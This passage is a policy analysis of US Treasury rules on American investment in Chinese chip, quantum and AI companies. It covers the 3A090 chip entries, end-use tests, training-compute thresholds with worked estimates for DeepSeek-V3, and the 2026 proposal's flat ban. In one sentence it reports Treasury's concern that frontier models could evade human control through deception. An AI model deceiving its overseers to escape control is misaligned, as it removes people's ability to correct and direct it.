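The new packaging definition added 2.5-dimensional assembly, in which dies sit side by side on a shared base with dense wiring. Manufacturers often use this method to combine AI processors with fast memory, so the notice's narrower wording could have missed an important part of the AI chip supply chain. The extension to networks that link quantum computers closed a similar gap, because several small machines might eventually work together as one larger one.

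The change from "producing" to "developing" a quantum computer matters for start-ups because, under the final rule, developing covers work before serial production, including design and prototypes. A company with one experimental machine is therefore clearly covered. Treasury added that modifying another company's product counts as development only if the change is "substantive", which excludes routine maintenance and repair.

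### How Commerce moved the chip-design line

When Treasury published the notice, entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it had high processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia had kept its A800, a processor for the Chinese market, outside the entry by giving it a slower connection.

In October 2023, Commerce dropped the connection test. The revised entry 3A090.a covers any chip with a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The entry also covers chips scoring at least 1,600 if their performance is high enough relative to their area. Commerce put some less powerful data-centre chips into a separate entry, 3A090.b.

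Treasury cited only 3A090.a in the 2024 proposal. Investment in a Chinese company designing a chip like the A800 thus moved from notifiable to prohibited, mainly because of a decision by Commerce. Investment in a company whose best chips fall under 3A090.b remained notifiable. Commerce published further corrections and clarifications in April 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). Investors in chip designers therefore have to follow Commerce's amendments as well as Treasury's.

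### Which comments got an answer

In the 2024 proposal, Treasury presented several of its AI changes as responses to comments on the notice, but it mentioned no comments in its discussion of chips, supercomputers and quantum technology. Although Treasury said it had considered every letter, the public cannot tell from that discussion which changes commenters prompted or why Treasury dropped the narrower options it had raised itself.

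Treasury gave fuller answers in the final rule. Commenters had objected to notifications for older chips, which are widely available and, in their view, pose little risk. One suggested that a company might focus on compliance at the expense of research. Treasury replied that even older chips can contribute to military and surveillance capabilities. It also argued that an investor's help is especially valuable in this industry because developing and manufacturing chips is complex and expensive. The research objection seems weak given Treasury's estimate that compliance would cost at most about $29,000 per deal. The notifications may also be useful. Investors must state which generation of manufacturing technology the company uses, so Treasury could see whether American money is going to factories just short of the banned level.

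Other commenters wanted Treasury to require notification of investments in advanced chips instead of banning them. One argued that the ban could stop American companies from diversifying their supply chains by investing in non-US companies with operations in China. The argument was relevant because Treasury had asked in the notice for examples of investments in Chinese chip companies that would benefit US security. Treasury answered only that some deals might qualify for an exception or a national interest exemption, so a company would have to show that its deal is unusual.

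A commenter complained that the ban could affect research and commercial uses of quantum computers, and asked Treasury to exclude some medical and geological applications, as Treasury had tried to do for sensors. Treasury refused because of the risk to encryption. It also kept the phrase "critical components", although it had asked in the 2024 proposal how to make the phrase clearer. The final rule gives the two cooling devices only as examples, so an investor in a maker of lasers or control electronics has to judge whether the maker's products are critical. The notice's wording was narrower and much easier to apply because it named only the two devices.

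A company that sells products or services to a covered company is itself covered only if it carries out a listed activity. A supplier of cleaning chemicals to an advanced chip factory is normally outside the rule, but the maker of the factory's etching machines is covered.

### Chips, quantum and supercomputing in the 2026 proposal

In the notice, Treasury treated supercomputing as part of the chip sector because advanced chips make supercomputers possible. Supercomputing is now a separate sector under the COINS Act. The act also covers Russia, as Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) notes, so an American buying into a Russian chip factory would face restrictions under this programme too.

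In the 2026 proposal, Treasury organises the restrictions around "prohibited technologies" and "notifiable technologies". Until new regulations take effect, investors must still apply the fabrication and supercomputer figures that Treasury first published in August 2023. Under the 2024 rule, Treasury must periodically reassess its computing thresholds for AI, but it has no similar obligation for those figures. As processors improve, a machine will need fewer of them to reach 100 petaflops, so more ordinary data centres will meet the definition of a supercomputer.

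## AI systems: from intended use to training compute

Under Treasury's 2023 proposal, coverage of AI would depend only on what the Chinese company designed its software to do. The notice sets no threshold for an AI system's size or abilities, or for the computing power used to train it, although it sorts chips largely by technical measures, such as the number of layers in a memory chip. Treasury wanted to reach companies whose AI had serious national security applications, without covering those that made only consumer products or other civilian software.

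### The end-use tests in the notice

Treasury defined an AI system very broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system that pursues given objectives by producing outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers large language models, but also spam filters and software that recommends films. Treasury therefore had to rely almost entirely on its list of end uses to narrow the scope.

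Treasury was less committed to a ban for AI than for chips or quantum technology. It described only "a potential approach", which was to ban investment in companies developing AI software "designed to be exclusively used" for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. It was also considering a notification requirement for companies developing AI software exclusively for:

- cybersecurity, digital forensics or penetration testing (attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses)
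- controlling robots
- listening secretly to live conversations
- tracking people's location without their cooperation, for example with automatic licence plate readers
- facial recognition

For both lists, Treasury asked whether to replace "exclusively" with "primarily". Suppose a Chinese company writes software that recognises objects in drone footage, and sells four-fifths of its licences to the army and the rest to farmers. The company could argue that the ban does not apply because it did not design the software exclusively for military use. Under "primarily", the ban probably would apply. But the notice does not explain how to identify a primary use. If sales were the measure, a company could fall under the ban because the army's share of its sales rose from 45 to 55 percent, even if its software had not changed.

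Neither version covers a general-purpose language model. Its developer trains it to answer questions, translate and write code, and an army planner and a schoolteacher can use the same model. Under the notice, an American could therefore have bought a stake in the developer of China's most capable language model without even notifying Treasury, as long as the company made none of the listed products.

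### Too broad, too narrow or beside the point

Commenters criticized the tests as either too broad or too narrow, according to Treasury's 2024 proposal, which did not name them. Some thought the ban could cover civilian uses of AI. This worry seems reasonable for the "primarily" wording but less so for "exclusively", since software made only for an army has few civilian users. Others wanted the ban to include frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) and wanted Treasury to identify them by technical parameters.

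The two complaints are compatible. Under the notice, an investor would have had to notify Treasury about investing in a company that makes facial recognition for unlocking phones, but not about investing in one whose chatbot could help design weapons.

Matt Pottinger wanted bans instead of notification for certain software and AI deals because Beijing can obtain technology from any firm in China. The same point undermines end-use tests, since a developer may honestly intend its model for schools and still have to give it to the army.

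### What the 2024 proposal changed

Treasury rewrote the end-use tests and added a second way for a company to be covered. The ban would apply to AI systems designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and to any system the Chinese company intends for such use. The company with the drone software would therefore be covered if it intended the software for military use, even if it also sold it to sheep farmers.

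Systems outside the ban but "designed to be used" for those purposes would be notifiable. A developer that designs a system partly for an army probably intends the army to use it, so this category may be nearly empty.

Treasury removed the separate entries for facial recognition, location tracking and secret listening from the notification list. It instead gave image recognition, location tracking and listening devices as examples of how a system might serve intelligence or mass surveillance. Software for unlocking phones would thus come off the list, while investment in similar software for a city's police cameras could be banned. Systems that the company intended for cybersecurity, forensics, penetration testing or robot control remained notifiable.

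The second way was training compute, the total number of computational operations used to train a model. Treasury said it was responding to the request to cover frontier models. It reasoned that powerful models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that the models could evade human control through deception. They could also make military decisions faster and more accurate. Treasury proposed a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because these models could help people design biological weapons even if trained with much less compute.

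The table shows the options in the 2024 proposal and the figures Treasury chose in the final rule. A model has to exceed the figure to be covered.

| Requirement | Options in the 2024 proposal (operations) | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, any model | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Ban, mainly biological data | 10^23 or 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Notification | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | 10^23 |

These options include both figures from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they used mainly biological data. Treasury cited the order as the source of its new definition of an AI system, but not of the compute options. The order was probably a starting point for those too, since Treasury's list of dangers also closely follows the order's. But Treasury adopted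 neither figure for its bans, setting the general threshold at a tenth of the order's and the biological threshold at ten times the order's.

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. This did not affect the outbound rule, because Treasury had written the definition into its own regulations.

### Working out where a model falls

Investors can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

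compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24, operations. If the developer is Chinese, an American may invest in it but has to notify Treasury. For a model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data, the estimate is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and the investment is prohibited. The advance notice would not have covered either developer if it had built its model for general use.

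The notification threshold of 10^23 operations is low. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.2 × 10^23 operations. By 2024, almost any company training a competitive language model from scratch would have passed the threshold. A low threshold suits the notification tier because the tier is meant to help Treasury see where money is going.

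The line for the ban is harder to defend. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its DeepSeek-V3 model a week before the final rule took effect. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the level for a ban. (An investor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the rule prohibited the deal.)

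DeepSeek reported that the base version of V3 beat the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it ran. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train that model, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Under a compute threshold, Americans could therefore be barred from investing in a Chinese company with a less efficient training method but allowed to invest in a rival with a better model, which is nearly the opposite of what Treasury wanted.

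Treasury recognised that compute might be a poor guide to ability. In the 2024 proposal, it asked whether to account for specialised models trained on high-quality data, which may need less compute. It also asked about techniques that improve performance, including "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers. The only such adjustment in the final thresholds is a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

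Even so, compute has some advantages over intended use. A developer can calculate training compute before anyone knows what the model can do, and the figure does not depend on the developer's honesty about its customers. Using compute also let Treasury cover general-purpose models, which the notice had missed.

### Models built from other models

One commenter on the 2024 proposal noted that a developer might stay below a threshold by combining smaller models or training a model to learn from existing ones. Treasury answered in the final rule that the thresholds refer to combined compute. A company that merges several trained models has to add up the operations used to train each model and to combine them. In distillation, where one model learns from another, the compute for both counts.

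A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the level for notification. If its developer trained it to imitate the 400-billion-parameter model above, the total would exceed 3.6 × 10^25 and the investment would be prohibited. Counting the larger model's operations closes a loophole, but a start-up with a small model can then fall under the same ban as a leading laboratory. For the end-use tests, Treasury assesses each version of a system separately, because a later version may be designed for a different purpose.

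Many companies don't train models but put another developer's chatbot into their own products. Commenters wanted Treasury to narrow its definition of an AI system so that the rule would not cover these companies, and one asked for an exclusion for medical AI. Treasury kept the broad definition, because any AI system that met one of the end-use or compute tests could contribute to a country's military or surveillance capabilities. However, it clarified that the rule covers a company that uses someone else's model only if the company also develops an AI system, for instance by designing one or by substantively modifying the model it uses. Treasury gave removing a model's safeguards as an example of such a modification.

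The final rule also exempts companies that customise or fine-tune another developer's model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A Chinese hospital chain could fine-tune a very large model to summarise its patient records and remain open to American investors. The exemption does not apply if the work is for military purposes, government intelligence, mass surveillance, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control. It also does not cover a start-up that fine-tunes the same model and sells the result. If the changes are substantive, the start-up apparently has to count the original developer's compute as well as its own.

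### Can an investor check the figures?

If a developer has published its model for download, an investor can confirm the number of parameters, but the number of training tokens is much harder to confirm because a finished model does not contain a record of its training data. The effect of a misreported token count depends on how close the model is to a threshold. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the training compute would be 1.26 × 10^25 operations, and a deal that looked notifiable would be prohibited. The 400-billion-parameter model would be above the threshold even if its developer had used only a third of the tokens it reported.

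A second estimate comes from the hardware used. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800s. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each processor would have had to average about 330 trillion operations per second. That is roughly a third of the chip's top speed for 16-bit calculations, which is plausible for a large training run. The two figures are therefore consistent, although both come from DeepSeek. An investor with access to a company's cloud bills or data-centre records could check more reliably.

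Distillation is the most difficult case. A start-up may have trained its model on answers from a commercial chatbot of undisclosed size. In that case, neither the investor nor the start-up could confidently calculate the total training compute. Treasury's standard of a reasonable and diligent inquiry partly protects an investor who asks and cannot find out, but it does not settle whether the company is above the compute threshold.

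A commenter warned that Treasury would need technical staff to keep up with the AI market. Treasury replied that it had drawn on experts at other agencies and would continue to do so.

### The 2026 proposal drops the thresholds

In October 2026, Treasury proposed dropping both the end-use tests and the compute thresholds. Its draft would prohibit investment in a covered Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system. According to Wiseman and Tang, "super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred term for AI. It does not refer here to AI far more capable than people, which is what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence".

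The draft's definition includes almost anything that runs on a model. Rhodium Group lists agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones as examples. A company that makes warehouse robots could therefore be covered on the same terms as the developer of a leading language model.

The table compares the treatment of six Chinese companies, assuming that each deal is of a covered type, no exception applies and the company is not on a US government blacklist.

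| What the company develops | Notice (2023) | Final rule (2024) | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software only for the army | Ban under consideration | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Small facial-recognition model for unlocking phones | Notifiable | Not covered | Prohibited |
| Small model for controlling warehouse robots | Notifiable | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| General-purpose model, 70 billion parameters | Not covered | Notifiable | Prohibited |
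| DeepSeek-V3 | Not covered | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| General-purpose model, 400 billion parameters | Not covered | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI advancing too fast for a single benchmark to pick out the advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 supports that view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim more generally as stopping adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

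Compute turned out to be a poor measure of language models, but this does not make the phone-unlocking company any more dangerous, and it does not by itself justify a ban on everything below the threshold. Treasury could have lowered the threshold for the ban or kept a notification tier for less capable systems.

Because the draft excludes many stock purchases, Americans could presumably still buy shares in a listed Chinese company that develops AI. Wiseman and Tang describe the $50,000 minimum as applying to all the rules, whereas Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) describes an exception only from the duty to notify. The difference matters for AI because the draft has no notification tier for it. On Radar Digital's reading, even a stake below $50,000 in a Chinese AI start-up would be prohibited.

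Treasury also wants to reach AI companies that move abroad. Rhodium Group connects this to Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and moved its legal home to Singapore. Treasury struggled to justify its review of an investment in Manus by Benchmark Capital, an American venture firm. The draft would cover companies under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, including control by contract. It would also take into account where a company mainly does business, regardless of its formal headquarters.

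Under a flat ban, investors would not need to calculate training compute, but they would still have to decide whether a company develops AI or only uses it. Many manufacturers and software companies adapt models for their products, so that question could become the main source of uncertainty. Treasury would also lose most of the information it gets from AI notifications, because investors would not file them for prohibited deals.

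The draft largely does what Pottinger wanted and goes further, since he called for a ban only on certain software and AI deals. But Rhodium Group reports different reasoning. If the problem is that compute no longer identifies advanced models, a better measure could bring the two tiers back. Pottinger's argument implies that no measure would help, because Beijing could demand the technology however well Treasury had classified it.
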